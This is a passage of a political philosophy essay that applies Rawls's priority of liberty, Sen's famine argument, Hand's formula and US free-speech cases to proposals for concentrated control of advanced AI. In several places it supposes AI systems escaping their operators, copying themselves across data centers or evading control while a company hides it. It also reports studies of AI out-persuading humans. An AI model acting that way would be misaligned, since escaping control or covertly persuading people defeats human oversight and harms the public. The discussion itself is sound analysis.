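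World Politics Review's *The African Lions* summarizes Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) as defining development as the expansion of individual freedom and treating growth in national income as too narrow a measure. On that definition, a country that grows rich while jailing its critics has developed in one way but not in another. A defender of Lee may complain that Sen builds his conclusion into his definition, and the complaint is partly fair, because the definition doesn't settle whether a hungry family should want food or the vote first.

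Sen's argument about famine is stronger because it concerns what governments do. He says that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In China, where the government faced no opposition newspapers or elections, between 23 and 30 million people died from 1958 to 1961 after the Great Leap Forward failed. People who can vote, protest and publish can draw attention to hunger, and a government that wants to stay in office has a reason to respond. Sen extends the point to economic and social disasters in general. He says people may hardly miss these political incentives in good times, but the incentives become very valuable when something goes wrong.

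Poor people need a political voice partly to get their basic needs met, because officials often don't know what people lack, or don't care, until someone forces them to deal with it. Sen's argument is therefore also a reply to the claim that poor people need these things before they need a voice. It fits Rawls's remark that a society's economic level needn't be especially high for the priority of liberty to apply.

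Porter and Gibbons cite Sen and the 2019 growth study but aren't persuaded that either settles the matter for existential risk. They point out that many scholars credit the peace and prosperity of democracies to liberal institutions in general, not to equal votes. Most of today's nondemocracies are also authoritarian, so we can learn little from their poor record about a liberal system with unequal votes, which hardly anyone has tried. This is a reasonable defense of the experiments they propose, but it does little to support putting AI under the control of a small group that answers to nobody, an arrangement that looks much more like the governments that did badly.

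### The same argument for AI

Applied to AI, the thesis would be that a single authority should control advanced AI until the technology is safe and has made everyone rich, and that people should get their full political liberties back afterwards. This is a reconstruction, and Lee's defenders needn't accept it.

The AI version of the argument is stronger than the original in one respect. A poor democracy that grows slowly can still become rich later, but extinction is permanent. A defender of concentrated control can therefore argue that unless liberty is delayed, society may not survive to enjoy it. She can also extend the old argument that voters are too impatient to invest enough, and say that they are too impatient to protect themselves enough against disasters.

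But she has much less evidence to offer. Citizens can see each year whether a dictatorship that promised prosperity is delivering growth, but they can't see whether one has prevented an extinction. Suppose a careful observer thinks concentrated control is equally likely to leave a 1 percent or a 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, at the lower risk and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, at the higher. After ten safe years, the observer should be only slightly more confident in the lower figure, at about 53 percent rather than 50.

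Porter and Gibbons similarly argue that nobody can wait until after an existential catastrophe to learn which political system handled it best. They suggest judging systems indirectly, by how well they promote informed, rational and long-term decisions. For AI, one could also look at safety tests, accidents and near misses. This evidence is useful, but under concentrated control the people who hold it also depend on it for their power. Shortages eventually expose a ruler's false growth figures, but a failed safety test may stay hidden until it is too late to prevent the harm.

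The same difficulty limits how far Sen's famine argument supports the other side. Famines recur, hungry people are visible, and survivors can punish the government, but human extinction would leave no voters to punish anyone. His argument applies best to smaller failures that might come first, such as a dangerous system escaping its operators for a day, because a free press could report them while there was still time to act.

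The wide variation in how dictatorships turn out also matters more in an AI transition. Zaire suffered terribly under Mobutu, but other countries could learn from its example, and its own people could eventually start again. If one authority controlled the most powerful AI in the world and turned out to be like Mobutu, there might be no other country left to learn from the mistake, and people might never get the chance to start again.

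### What happens to citizens' bargaining power

The most serious difference concerns the promise to restore liberty. Rulers who shared power in the past often did so because they needed the people asking for it to run the factories, fight and keep order, and fund the state through taxes. In June 1987 huge crowds of South Koreans demanded a direct presidential election, and a wave of strikes followed that summer. The government depended on these people's work, so it couldn't easily outlast the protests and strikes.

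A simple comparison shows why this might change. Suppose citizens demand the vote. Their ruler can share power and lose *c*, put the protests down by force and lose *r*, or sit out the strikes and tax refusals and lose *w*. A self-interested ruler shares power only if *c* is smaller than both *r* and *w*. Industrial growth tended to raise *w*, because a modern economy stops when skilled workers strike. Large conscript armies raised *r*, because conscripts may refuse to fire on their families.

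Advanced AI could lower both. If AI systems and robots do the work, a strike does the ruler little harm, and the state can fund itself from the machines' income instead of taxes on wages. If automated systems also handle surveillance and policing, the ruler no longer needs conscripts, who might refuse orders. The cost of sharing power, *c*, need not fall. Under the Lee thesis, growth was supposed to give people the means to end the dictatorship that produced it. Growth from AI could make a country far richer but leave its people with less bargaining power.

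Some of this is speculative. Governments still depend on people, including those who build, power and guard AI data centers. Rulers also don't always act from narrow self-interest. Some share power out of conviction, or because their supporters split, or because neighboring countries have done it. The regional waves in the data of Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that neighbors matter a good deal. But a single worldwide controller would have no democratic neighbors, and if AI kept the economy from slumping, there would be fewer of the crises that have often preceded democratization.

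Abundance might make rulers generous, since giving everyone a comfortable income would cost a very rich controller almost nothing. This is probably the best reason for hope about concentrated control, but a controller could share income forever without sharing power. Rawls's special conception rules out this exchange of political liberty for material comfort.

### The case for a short delay

A defender of concentrated control can reply that the comparison with South Korea and Taiwan overstates the loss of liberty. People there waited decades for political liberty because building an industrial economy takes that long. If the AI transition lasts five years, citizens might miss one or two elections, and no generation would grow up without political liberty. The growth studies are weak evidence about so short a delay, since the gains from democracy that they report build up over 25 years. And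 if a few years of control prevented extinction, very few people would later wish that their country had refused it.

This is a good reply to the charge that the delay would be too long, but the length of the delay depends on the promise being kept. Suppose a 30-year-old has fifty years left to live and there is a 10 percent chance that control never ends. She loses five years of liberty for certain and another 45 with a probability of 0.1, or 9.5 years on average. The chance of permanent control nearly doubles her expected loss, and it accounts for almost all of the expected loss for people born later.

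A short transition doesn't clearly make that chance smaller. During those five years, AI would take over the work that gives citizens their leverage, so the controller would reach the deadline with much more power than it had at the start, perhaps enough to make its rule permanent. The autocracies in Campos and colleagues' data lasted about seventeen years on average, and none had machines that could replace their workers and soldiers. The defender's case is most convincing if courts, armed forces and voters keep the means to end the arrangement on time, but control would then be much less concentrated than in the arrangement she set out to defend.

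## Restricting liberty only for the sake of liberty

A defender of route two accepts that the priority of liberty applies and relies on its exception, arguing that lowering the risk of extinction protects all the basic liberties. But Rawls attached conditions to the exception, and concentrated control has to meet them.

### Less liberty for everyone, or for some

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls divides the exception into two cases. In the first, everyone keeps the same liberties but in a less extensive form, and the restriction must strengthen "the total system of liberty shared by all." In the second, some citizens have less liberty than others, and the restriction must be acceptable to those with less.

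A bill of rights belongs to the first case. It prevents the majority from deciding certain questions, so voters have less political liberty than they would under unlimited majority rule. But every voter loses the same amount and gets better protection for her conscience and her person in return, so she exchanges one liberty for another and not for wealth. Rawls would have the people who design a constitution add such limits until the danger from weaker control over those in power equals the security gained.

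Rawls illustrates the second case with John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Mill thought everyone would gain, including people with only one vote, because wiser voters would tip close decisions toward the common good. Rawls compares the people with one vote to passengers who let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive as much as they do. If politics were like that, he says, plural voting might be perfectly just. But a defender of the scheme would have to show people with fewer votes that it made their other liberties safer. She couldn't justify it by pointing to better economic policy.

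Concentrated control falls under the second case. It differs from a bill of rights, which also takes a subject away from the majority but doesn't let a few people decide it as they like. If a company alone decides how to build and use advanced AI, its directors have a political power that everyone else lacks, so a defender of the arrangement has to justify it to the people it excludes. Rawls asks whether a representative citizen at an imagined constitutional convention would accept the arrangement, looking at it from the position of those with less political power. The defender therefore doesn't need to win a referendum, and a favorable opinion poll wouldn't be enough.

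### Regulation, restriction and the central range

Many limits on liberty don't need the exception. In his 1981 lecture, Rawls separates regulating a liberty from restricting it, a distinction he admits he failed to make at crucial points in the book. A chairman who lets only one person speak at a time regulates free speech, and without a rule like this nobody would be heard. If he forbids anyone to argue for socialism, he restricts it, because the ban applies to what people say.

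Regulation must leave intact what Rawls calls the central range of application of each liberty, the part people need to develop and use the two moral powers. For liberty of conscience, this range includes the internal life of religious associations and each person's freedom to choose a religion. For political speech, it includes the freedom to argue for revolutionary doctrines and to criticize the government without facing criminal charges. Rawls thinks a society can protect the central ranges of all the basic liberties together under reasonably favorable conditions.

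Rawls gives priority to the basic liberties as a family, so no single one is absolute. His main example is election law. Rich donors who pay for most political advertising can drown out everyone else, so a legislature may limit what they give to candidates in order to keep citizens' chances of influencing politics roughly equal. Rawls accepts such limits if they favor no doctrine, put no undue burden on any political group and are a rational way to achieve their purpose. They restrict one basic liberty to protect another. A finance minister couldn't use the same argument to limit speeches that frighten investors, because calming investors doesn't protect a basic liberty.

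### Hart's objection

The book's first principle required the "most extensive" system of liberties, and Hart objected that nobody can compare liberties by their extent. Suppose a judge forbids newspapers to print evidence until the jury has heard it. The order reduces freedom of the press and makes a fair trial more likely, but no common unit measures both. Rawls concedes that comparing liberties by extent works only in the simplest and least significant cases. The book also suggested judging the system by the rational interests of a representative equal citizen, but Hart found those interests too vague to decide anything.

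Rawls holds that a particular liberty is more or less significant depending on how essential it is to citizens' use of their moral powers in two "fundamental cases", or how necessary it is to protect that use. In the first case, citizens use their sense of justice to judge their society's main institutions and policies, for which they need the political liberties and freedom of thought. In the second, they use their reason to form, revise and pursue a view of the good over a complete life, for which they need liberty of conscience and freedom of association. The remaining basic liberties, such as those that the rule of law covers, help to guarantee these liberties.

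A judge's order to delay printing the details of a burglary for two weeks hardly affects anyone's ability to judge the government, whereas a permanent ban on reporting the trials of opposition leaders would badly impair it. The second order is worse even if it covers fewer trials.

Rawls adds that the scheme of liberties should be adequate for the two fundamental cases and isn't meant to maximize anything. He thinks it would be absurd, for example, to aim for the largest possible number of occasions on which people affirm their beliefs. A defender of route two therefore can't rest her case on the claim that extinction destroys the most liberty, though she can still say that it destroys everything both cases require. Her difficulty is that concentrated control takes away a significant liberty for certain, in return for a lower chance of losing all liberties. Rawls's notion of significance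 can be used to rank liberties, but not to weigh a certain loss against a possible one.

### What counts as evidence of danger

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allows the state to limit liberty of conscience to protect public order, because disorder endangers everyone's liberty. The state may do this only if it reasonably expects that public order will otherwise suffer. It must support this expectation with evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept, which means ordinary observation and uncontroversial scientific methods. The harm must be "reasonably certain or imminent"; a possible harm isn't enough, and in certain cases neither is a probable one.

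Rawls applies the standard to two old arguments for persecution. Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics by arguing that faith is the life of the soul, so corrupting it is worse than forging money. No observation could test that premise. Rousseau refused to tolerate religions that teach outsiders are damned, because he thought their followers could never live in peace with people they believed God would punish. This was a claim about behavior, and experience proved it wrong. Rawls considers Rousseau's mistake less fundamental because evidence could correct it. But he adds that psychological reasoning in advance of experience, however plausible, doesn't justify giving up toleration.

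The standard lets a government act before people are dying. In another example, rival religious sects are gathering weapons and forming armed bands. The government bans firearms and convicts anyone who has them in his house, even if he didn't know about them, unless he can prove that somebody else put them there. Innocent people may go to prison under this law. Rawls thinks citizens could still accept it as the smaller loss of liberty, so long as the penalties were not too severe, because a civil war would threaten them more. The fighting has not started when the government passes the law, but anyone can already see the armed bands.

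### The case from extinction

The firearms law supports the case for concentrated control. If citizens may accept some wrongful convictions to avoid a civil war, they could presumably accept more to avoid extinction. Rawls even imagines a case in which the rule could permit slavery, where city-states that have always killed prisoners of war agree to enslave them instead. Since every citizen risks capture and the slavery isn't hereditary, he thinks the change might be defensible as an improvement on killing, though exchanging prisoners would be better. He also grants people a right of self-preservation against those who would destroy "the basis of their existence."

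An opponent could reply that extinction isn't a loss of liberty. Rawls describes every liberty in terms of who is free, what constraints they are free from, and what they are free to do, and after extinction no one exists to be constrained. The defender has a good answer for living people. Killing them violates the integrity of the person, which is itself a basic liberty, and cuts short the complete life for which they have the other liberties. This answer doesn't work as well for people who would never be born.

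The defender can also argue that safety comes before rights in general. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that some rights are basic because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. His chapter *Security and Subsistence* counts physical security among them, meaning protection from murder, torture, rape and assault. After September 11, 2001, some people said that citizens should bravely accept more danger to keep their civil liberties. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, points out that this reply fails if people can enjoy their rights only when they are already safe from violence, because citizens would then be giving up the safety that made their rights worth having.

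According to Yonehara's *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge disputed Shue's claim with the example of a kidnap victim whose captors beat and starve him. The victim has neither security nor food, but Pogge says he still enjoys his right not to lose his nationality arbitrarily. Yonehara replies that the victim enjoys his nationality but doesn't enjoy it as a right. Whoever is correct, the example doesn't undermine route two, where the defender needs Shue's claim to hold for extinction. The claim is hardest to dispute in that case because extinction, unlike a kidnapping, would leave nobody to have any rights.

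Waldron argues in *Safety and security* that even if rights depend on security, security needn't have absolute priority. If people value security only for the sake of their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. They would do better to protect themselves partly and enjoy their liberties now, perhaps precariously. He adds that a necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other conditions can follow. To visit the moon, he would have to start astronaut training now, but that gives him no reason to train, because he will never go. Similarly, keeping people alive under a permanent despotism would meet one condition of liberty while ensuring that they never got the others.

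Waldron also counts assurance as part of security. A person who lives through years of terror and survives by luck hasn't been secure, because she couldn't make plans that depended on her safety. He notes that people want to be secure against arbitrary imprisonment as well as attack. Under concentrated control, a citizen might be safe from a rogue AI system but have no assurance of safety from the controller.

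The same problem arises in human rights law. The book chapter *The Right to Security* describes the trouble with treating security as a "meta-right" that underlies all the others, and recommends a narrow definition instead. Lazarus (2025) warns that the meta-right lends legitimacy to repressive policies and could undermine the whole human rights system.

### How the exception could swallow the rule

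The same could happen to the priority of liberty. Suppose a restriction counts as "for the sake of liberty" whenever it reduces the risk of extinction, however slightly. A government could then close universities so that fewer people learn to design pathogens, or force students to study biology so that more people learn to stop pathogens. It could also ban a religion that welcomes the end of the world, in case one believer tried to bring it about.

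Even the trade that Rawls most clearly ruled out, taking away a group's votes to make the country richer, would become permissible. A richer country can spend more on vaccines, shelters and AI safety research, all of which might slightly lower the risk of extinction. A minister would only have to mention this for the restriction to count as one made for the sake of liberty rather than wealth.

The priority of liberty collapses further if the government also adds up the liberties of future people. Suppose the future may hold a trillion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save, on average, a million lifetimes of liberty, so the government could justify imprisoning 900,000 innocent people for life to achieve that cut. The priority of liberty would no longer protect anyone from restrictions that could plausibly help humanity survive.

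A measure can reduce the risk of extinction and still make people less likely to keep their liberties. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and that otherwise people will keep their liberties, so they have a 90 percent chance of surviving with them. Giving one company control of advanced AI would lower the risk of extinction to 9 percent but add a 3 percent chance of permanent despotism. Because these outcomes are mutually exclusive, the chance of surviving with liberties would fall to 88 percent (100 − 9 − 3). The measure would be justified under a rule based only on extinction risk, even though it makes the loss of liberty more likely.

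The defender may object that despotism isn't as bad as extinction. Suppose that under the despotism a citizen would keep a share *d* of her liberty's full value, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The measure is then worth 0.88 + 0.03*d* to her, compared with 0.90 without it, so it helps only if *d* is more than two-thirds. This calculation leaves out the liberties that the citizen would lose while the company was in control, even if all went well. It also measures liberty on a single scale, which Rawls would reject, but the defender's own case needs some such comparison.

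A gentle despotism might pass this test. Rawls reports a classical liberal view that, if people had to choose, a good sovereign who respected liberty of conscience and the rule of law would be far better than political liberty without those protections. But citizens under a permanent despotism would have no way to keep the ruler good, and his successors might be worse. Being alive under a tyrant surely has great value apart from liberty, but the defender can't appeal to that value here because route two allows only reasons of liberty.

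### Attempts to stop the collapse

The most obvious remedy is to forbid adding up liberties across people, as Rawls already does. When he allows a society to restrict an intolerant sect that endangers its free institutions, he says that the aim isn't to maximize liberty and that nobody may suppress the liberties of some just to give others more. Each restriction has to make sense from the standpoint of an equal citizen, including those left with less liberty. The 900,000 prisoners could therefore reject their imprisonment, however many people might be born later.

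This remedy rules out adding up gains and losses across people, but a citizen can still weigh the chances within her own life, as Rawls has her do with the firearms law. One careful person might give up her vote to lower her risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point, while another might refuse even for five. Rawls doesn't say how large the reduction must be, and he admits that his account can't replace judgment. It is also unclear whether the representative citizen speaks for people who will never exist if humanity dies out. If she does, their huge numbers may still influence the decision, even if no one adds up their interests.

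Another remedy is to allow a restriction only if no less restrictive measure would work. In the lecture, Rawls says that a government may restrict the content of speech only if there is no other way to prevent a greater loss of basic liberties. He is more lenient about election rules. He calls a rule unreasonable once a much less restrictive and equally effective one is known and available, but he doesn't require the least restrictive rule, since people may not know which rule that is.

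Suppose the invented example included a second measure, inspectors who answer to the courts and the legislature. They would lower the risk of extinction to 9.2 percent and add only a 0.3 percent chance of despotism. Citizens would then have a 90.5 percent chance of surviving with their liberties, which is better than under either the company or no measure. But the inspectors are slightly less effective than the company against extinction, so the defender can say that no *equally* effective alternative exists. She could say this about almost any rival proposal, because two measures rarely have exactly the same effect. The requirement works only if "effective" means effective at protecting the liberties as a whole. Even then, nobody can try both measures on the same world and compare the results.

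That means counting the liberties that people might lose to the controller, a requirement that also comes from Rawls. He says that setting up a law enforcement agency is rational only if its cost and the danger that it will wrongly interfere with people's freedom are together less than the loss of liberty without it. The same reasoning applies to an AI controller, which might need far more power than a police force. In the invented example, the company fails this requirement and the inspectors meet it.

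But the requirement depends on numbers that nobody has. If the company's control added only a 0.5 percent chance of despotism, it would give citizens the same 90.5 percent chance as the inspectors, and the requirement would no longer give a reason to prefer either option. The people best placed to estimate the added chance would often be those who wanted the power. The requirement also does little to prevent small restrictions that give nobody much power. Banning one tiny apocalyptic church would hardly make despotism more likely, so a government could claim that even a negligible cut in extinction risk justified the ban. Rawls's notion of significance helps, because the ban takes away the central range of the church members' liberty of conscience. But significance alone doesn't determine how large a risk would justify the ban.

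Requiring evidence that everyone can assess rules out most of these small cases. The government would have to show evidence of danger from that church, and a story about what one believer might do wouldn't be enough. It would also have to give citizens evidence for its estimates of extinction and despotism. If researchers could repeatedly show independent experts that a type of system escaped its operators, the danger would be open to public argument in a way that Aquinas's claim about souls never was. A forecast based only on how a very intelligent machine would have to think is closer to Rousseau's reasoning about religious believers.

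Taken literally, though, the standard in section 34 is too strict. A 10 percent chance of extinction is not certain and may not be imminent, but few people would want their government to ignore it. Societies learned that Rousseau was wrong by tolerating the religions he feared, whereas nobody could learn from an extinction. The defender may reasonably ask for a lower standard of probability when the harm is this great, but if the standard keeps falling as the harm grows, the same collapse occurs.

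Some evidence may also be too dangerous to publish, such as an AI system's instructions for making a pathogen. A government could show it only to judges, opposition legislators and outside scientists. This would be better than asking citizens to trust the controller, but citizens would still have to trust the people who had seen it. If those people disagreed, most citizens couldn't check who was right and would need to be able to argue about it openly. Rawls's test for restricting political speech itself is stricter and depends on whether free institutions can still work and preserve themselves.

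## When danger to free institutions justifies restricting liberty

### Tolerating the intolerant

A free society may contain people who would abolish its freedoms if they took power. In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines a religious sect of this kind and considers what other citizens may do about it. He thinks the same reasoning applies, with suitable changes, to political parties that would suppress constitutional liberties.

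Rawls doubts that the sect could complain if the others suppressed it. A person can complain only when someone violates a principle he accepts, and the sect's members don't accept equal liberty. One of them might answer that he holds everyone, himself included, to the principle that all must obey God. Rawls replies that people in the original position couldn't let any person or church settle religious truth for everybody, because each citizen must keep the right to decide what his own religious duties are.

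It doesn't follow that the tolerant may suppress the sect. Other citizens can object on their own account, since denying anyone equal liberty without a sufficient reason is unjust. Rawls thinks the tolerant have such a reason only when they believe, sincerely and on good grounds, that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

Rawls expects an intolerant sect to endanger free institutions only rarely, because just institutions tend to win people over. After years in which police protect their chapel and courts hear their cases, many of the sect's members come to value those institutions. But a sect might be strong enough at the start to impose its will, or it might grow so fast that its members have no time to change. Rawls calls this a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve."

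Fast growth is the more worrying possibility with AI. A faction that wanted to overthrow a constitution used to need years to recruit enough officials, soldiers and voters, and during those years its members lived under the laws they hoped to abolish. If AI systems could do the recruits' work, a faction might become dangerous in months without persuading anyone to join. Rawls's case for patience would be much weaker against such a faction. Even so, section 35 does little to justify concentrated control, because it lets citizens restrict only the liberty of the intolerant. Concentrated control takes political liberty from everyone outside the controlling group, almost none of whom threaten anybody.

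### Germany's party bans

The political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in 1937 that democracies should use the law against parties that set out to destroy them. He called this "militant democracy." West Germany adopted the idea in its 1949 constitution, which lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order." The court takes this phrase to cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

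In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court calls a party ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organized enemy, but a double-edged one. When the court banned the Communist Party of Germany in 1956, it held that it could ban a party even if the party had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. It abandoned that position when it ruled on the National Democratic Party (NPD), as it explained in *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). The court now requires "specific and weighty indications" that a party could at least possibly succeed, although the party needn't pose a specific danger yet. The NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and the judges found that it worked systematically toward this goal. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the federal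 parliament or any state parliament, and the court refused to ban it.

In January 2024 the court imposed a milder measure on the same party, by then renamed Die Heimat, excluding it from state funding for six years (*The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*, 2024). According to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*, this was the first ruling of its kind, under a power Germany introduced in 2017.

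The 1956 test conflicts with section 35, since a party that can't succeed doesn't endanger the constitution. The 2017 test is closer to Rawls but still more permissive, because it requires only that the party could succeed, while Rawls requires a well-founded belief in danger. A defender of concentrated control might therefore prefer the German standard, since AI surely could destroy free institutions and she could say that this possibility is enough. But the court applies its standard to a particular organization trying to abolish the constitutional order. Elected bodies have to bring the case, independent judges hear the party's defense, and everyone else keeps all their political rights.

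### From *Schenck* to *Brandenburg*

In his 1981 lecture, Rawls argues for protecting revolutionaries much more strongly than German law does. He reaches this position by examining a series of decisions in which the US Supreme Court tried to define when a government may punish political speech.

The series began in 1919, just after the First World War. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had sent leaflets against the draft to men who were due to serve. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for a unanimous court, upheld his conviction on the ground that Congress may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of evils it has a right to prevent. A week later Holmes upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had already run for president four times. Debs had said in a speech that the master class had declared the war for its own ends and that workers had everything to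 lose by it. He hadn't urged violence. Holmes found it sufficient that Debs meant to obstruct recruiting and that his speech would probably have that effect. As Rawls points out, the danger was that listeners would find Debs convincing and act accordingly.

Rawls traces the mistake to Holmes's theory of criminal attempts, in which judges consider how likely an act was to cause harm. A judge who applies this theory to speech sees a dangerous speech as something like an ordinary crime and overlooks what political speech is for. This would explain why Holmes voted to jail Debs in wartime but dissented in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), where he seems to have thought the defendant harmless.

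The majority in *Gitlow* upheld the conviction of a socialist who had published a call for revolution. They presumed that the legislature had judged the danger correctly, and they warned that a "single revolutionary spark" might smolder and then burst into a great fire. Rawls compares this view to that of Thomas Hobbes, who thought political order extremely fragile. He sides with John Locke, who held that people don't revolt unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other way to end it. On Locke's view, speeches alone won't bring down a moderately well-governed democracy. Its leaders should take widespread calls for revolution as a warning that something is badly wrong. Revolutionaries also give reasons, so banning their advocacy stops citizens from discussing whether those reasons are good.

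Justice Louis Brandeis came much closer to Rawls's view in *Whitney v. California* (1927), a case about a woman who had helped organize a communist party. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence," and that only an emergency could justify repression. Rawls admires this opinion but thinks it allows too much restriction. Brandeis would let a state restrict speech to prevent serious "political, economic, or moral" injury, and almost any government could claim to face one of those.

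In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the court upheld the convictions of American Communist Party leaders. In Rawls's view, it interpreted the rule so loosely that the rule no longer protected anyone. The series ended, for the time being, with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which a Ku Klux Klan leader won his appeal. A state may now punish someone for advocating force only if he aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Rawls calls this doctrine much better because it accepts that arguing for revolution has a legitimate place in a democracy.

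### Hand's formula and extinction

The *Dennis* court took its reasoning from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the court below. Hand told courts to ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability," justifies the invasion of free speech needed to avoid the danger. If *p* is the probability of the evil, *G* its gravity and *B* the restriction's harm, Hand's formula permits a necessary restriction when *pG* > *B*.

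Hand was thinking of a communist revolution, but the formula gives far more extreme results for extinction. Suppose a newspaper campaigns against a law on AI safety, and the government believes that without the law there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or eight million. Few people would weigh one newspaper, or even one national election, above eight million lives. If the government cut its estimate to one in a million, the expected number of deaths would still be 8,000.

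A more careful version would count only the part of the risk that closing the newspaper removes. But if closing it removed just one ten-thousandth of the 0.1 percent risk, the government could still claim to save 800 lives on average. The same arithmetic can also favor keeping the newspaper open. Its reporters might uncover a safety failure that a company had hidden, and if this lowered the risk by the same amount, closing the paper would lead to 800 more deaths on average. Nobody can estimate such tiny changes in probability well enough to say which effect is larger. In practice the answer would depend on who made the estimate, usually the government whose policy the newspaper opposed.

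Rawls would object to Hand's formula even if the estimates were perfect, because he says it belongs to a doctrine that seeks the greatest net sum of social advantages and weighs free speech against all the others. Someone who reasons this way has no special reason to care whether a danger is imminent, and discounts a remote disaster only to the extent that it is less probable. Rawls concedes that from this standpoint Brandeis's demand for imminence can look irrational and "sometimes even suicidal." But he thinks Brandeis was right to see free discussion as the way a democracy protects itself from future dangers, and the priority of liberty forbids a government to suspend free discussion for a larger total of other goods.

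Another reason to distrust the formula when the danger is AI is that citizens disagree about *p*, and its value is one of the main political questions about the technology. If officials can use their own high estimate to justify silencing people who dispute it, they suppress the criticism that might have corrected it. A low estimate can go uncorrected in the same way if officials silence people for spreading alarm.

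The defender of concentrated control can still reply, as on route two, that death destroys people's liberties, and so present the same calculation as one about liberty. Rawls therefore has to do more than ban trading liberty for other goods. He also has to say what kind of situation justifies restricting political speech, even for the sake of liberty.

### A constitutional crisis and a grave emergency

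Rawls says that a government may restrict political speech only in "a constitutional crisis of the requisite kind," meaning one in which free institutions can't operate effectively or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. He contrasts this with an emergency, which is a present or foreseeable threat of serious injury to a country or even the destruction of the state. A country can be in a terrible emergency without being in a constitutional crisis, because its parliament, courts and elections may be working well enough to deal with the threat.

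He sets this high standard because suppressing political speech always suspends democracy at least in part. Officials must be able to argue reasonably, from the facts of the present situation, that democratic institutions and their emergency procedures can't work. Announcing that the danger is grave and that they are taking effective action isn't enough. The suspension must also be temporary, and its only purpose must be to preserve those institutions and the other basic liberties.

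His first example is the American Civil War. The United States held congressional elections in 1862 and a presidential election in 1864, during the war. In August 1864 Abraham Lincoln thought he would probably lose, and the opposing party's platform called for an end to the fighting, so holding the election was plainly dangerous for the Union. Rawls nevertheless says that no constitutional crisis existed in those years, and that if there was none then, there has surely been none in the country's history before or since. This judgment is severe because it implies that nothing about the war could justify punishing Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman whom the army arrested in 1863 for an antiwar speech.

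The other example is invented, though many people in 1981 were debating a similar choice. A democracy in a military rivalry with an autocratic power decides that using nuclear weapons violates the principles of humanity. It renounces their use and starts to reduce its stock, hoping that its rival will do the same. Rawls agrees that this could be "a highly dangerous decision." He still thinks that citizens must be free to argue for it, since people need free discussion most when a choice is this dangerous. He also thinks that once they have properly made the decision, their government must carry it out.

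Rawls doesn't systematically distinguish a crisis from an emergency. He relies on American history and says we can often tell which is which. American history is weak support for so strong a rule, because the United States survived every danger on his list. A historian of a democracy that collapsed might draw the line elsewhere. Rawls limits his conclusion to countries with a vigorous tradition of democratic institutions, where he thinks a crisis need never arise unless the country is "simply overwhelmed from the outside." West Germany's constitution was only seven years old in 1956, so his reasoning doesn't clearly show that the Communist ban was unjustified.

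Rawls states the test for political speech, but it must apply at least as strictly to the vote, because canceling an election suspends democracy more completely than closing a newspaper does. So a defender of concentrated control who wants to take away equal political liberty has to show that a crisis of this kind exists.

### Whether AI could stop free institutions from working

AI could plausibly cause such a crisis through its speed, through secrecy, through mass persuasion or by strengthening an outside attacker.

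Speed looks like the most obvious problem, because a legislature may need a year to pass a law, while a dangerous AI system might copy itself across the world in an afternoon. A legislature can prepare for this by passing a law in advance that lets an official shut down a data center at once and requires a court to review the order within days. Democracies have long made such arrangements for nuclear attack, which would leave an American president only minutes to respond, and they have held elections throughout. Speed would create a constitutional crisis only if events moved too fast even for officials with these powers, and silencing citizens wouldn't help those officials act sooner.

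Secrecy is more serious, because voters and legislators can't respond to a danger they don't know about. If a company hid the fact that its strongest system had begun to evade control, even institutions that worked perfectly might not act in time. But secrecy is an argument for a freer press, inspectors with a right of entry, and protection for whistleblowers. Concentrated control would leave fewer outsiders able to find out what was happening.

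The best evidence concerns persuasion, and some of it is alarming. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Each participant rated a British policy position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation per participant by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

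AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were mostly unable to tell its false claims from its true ones, which is a problem for the view that discussion exposes falsehoods. But five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

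These participants had agreed to a conversation, and many voters wouldn't. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but people can refuse to have one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside such studies. This could change, since American campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, as CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered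 by AI* (2026).

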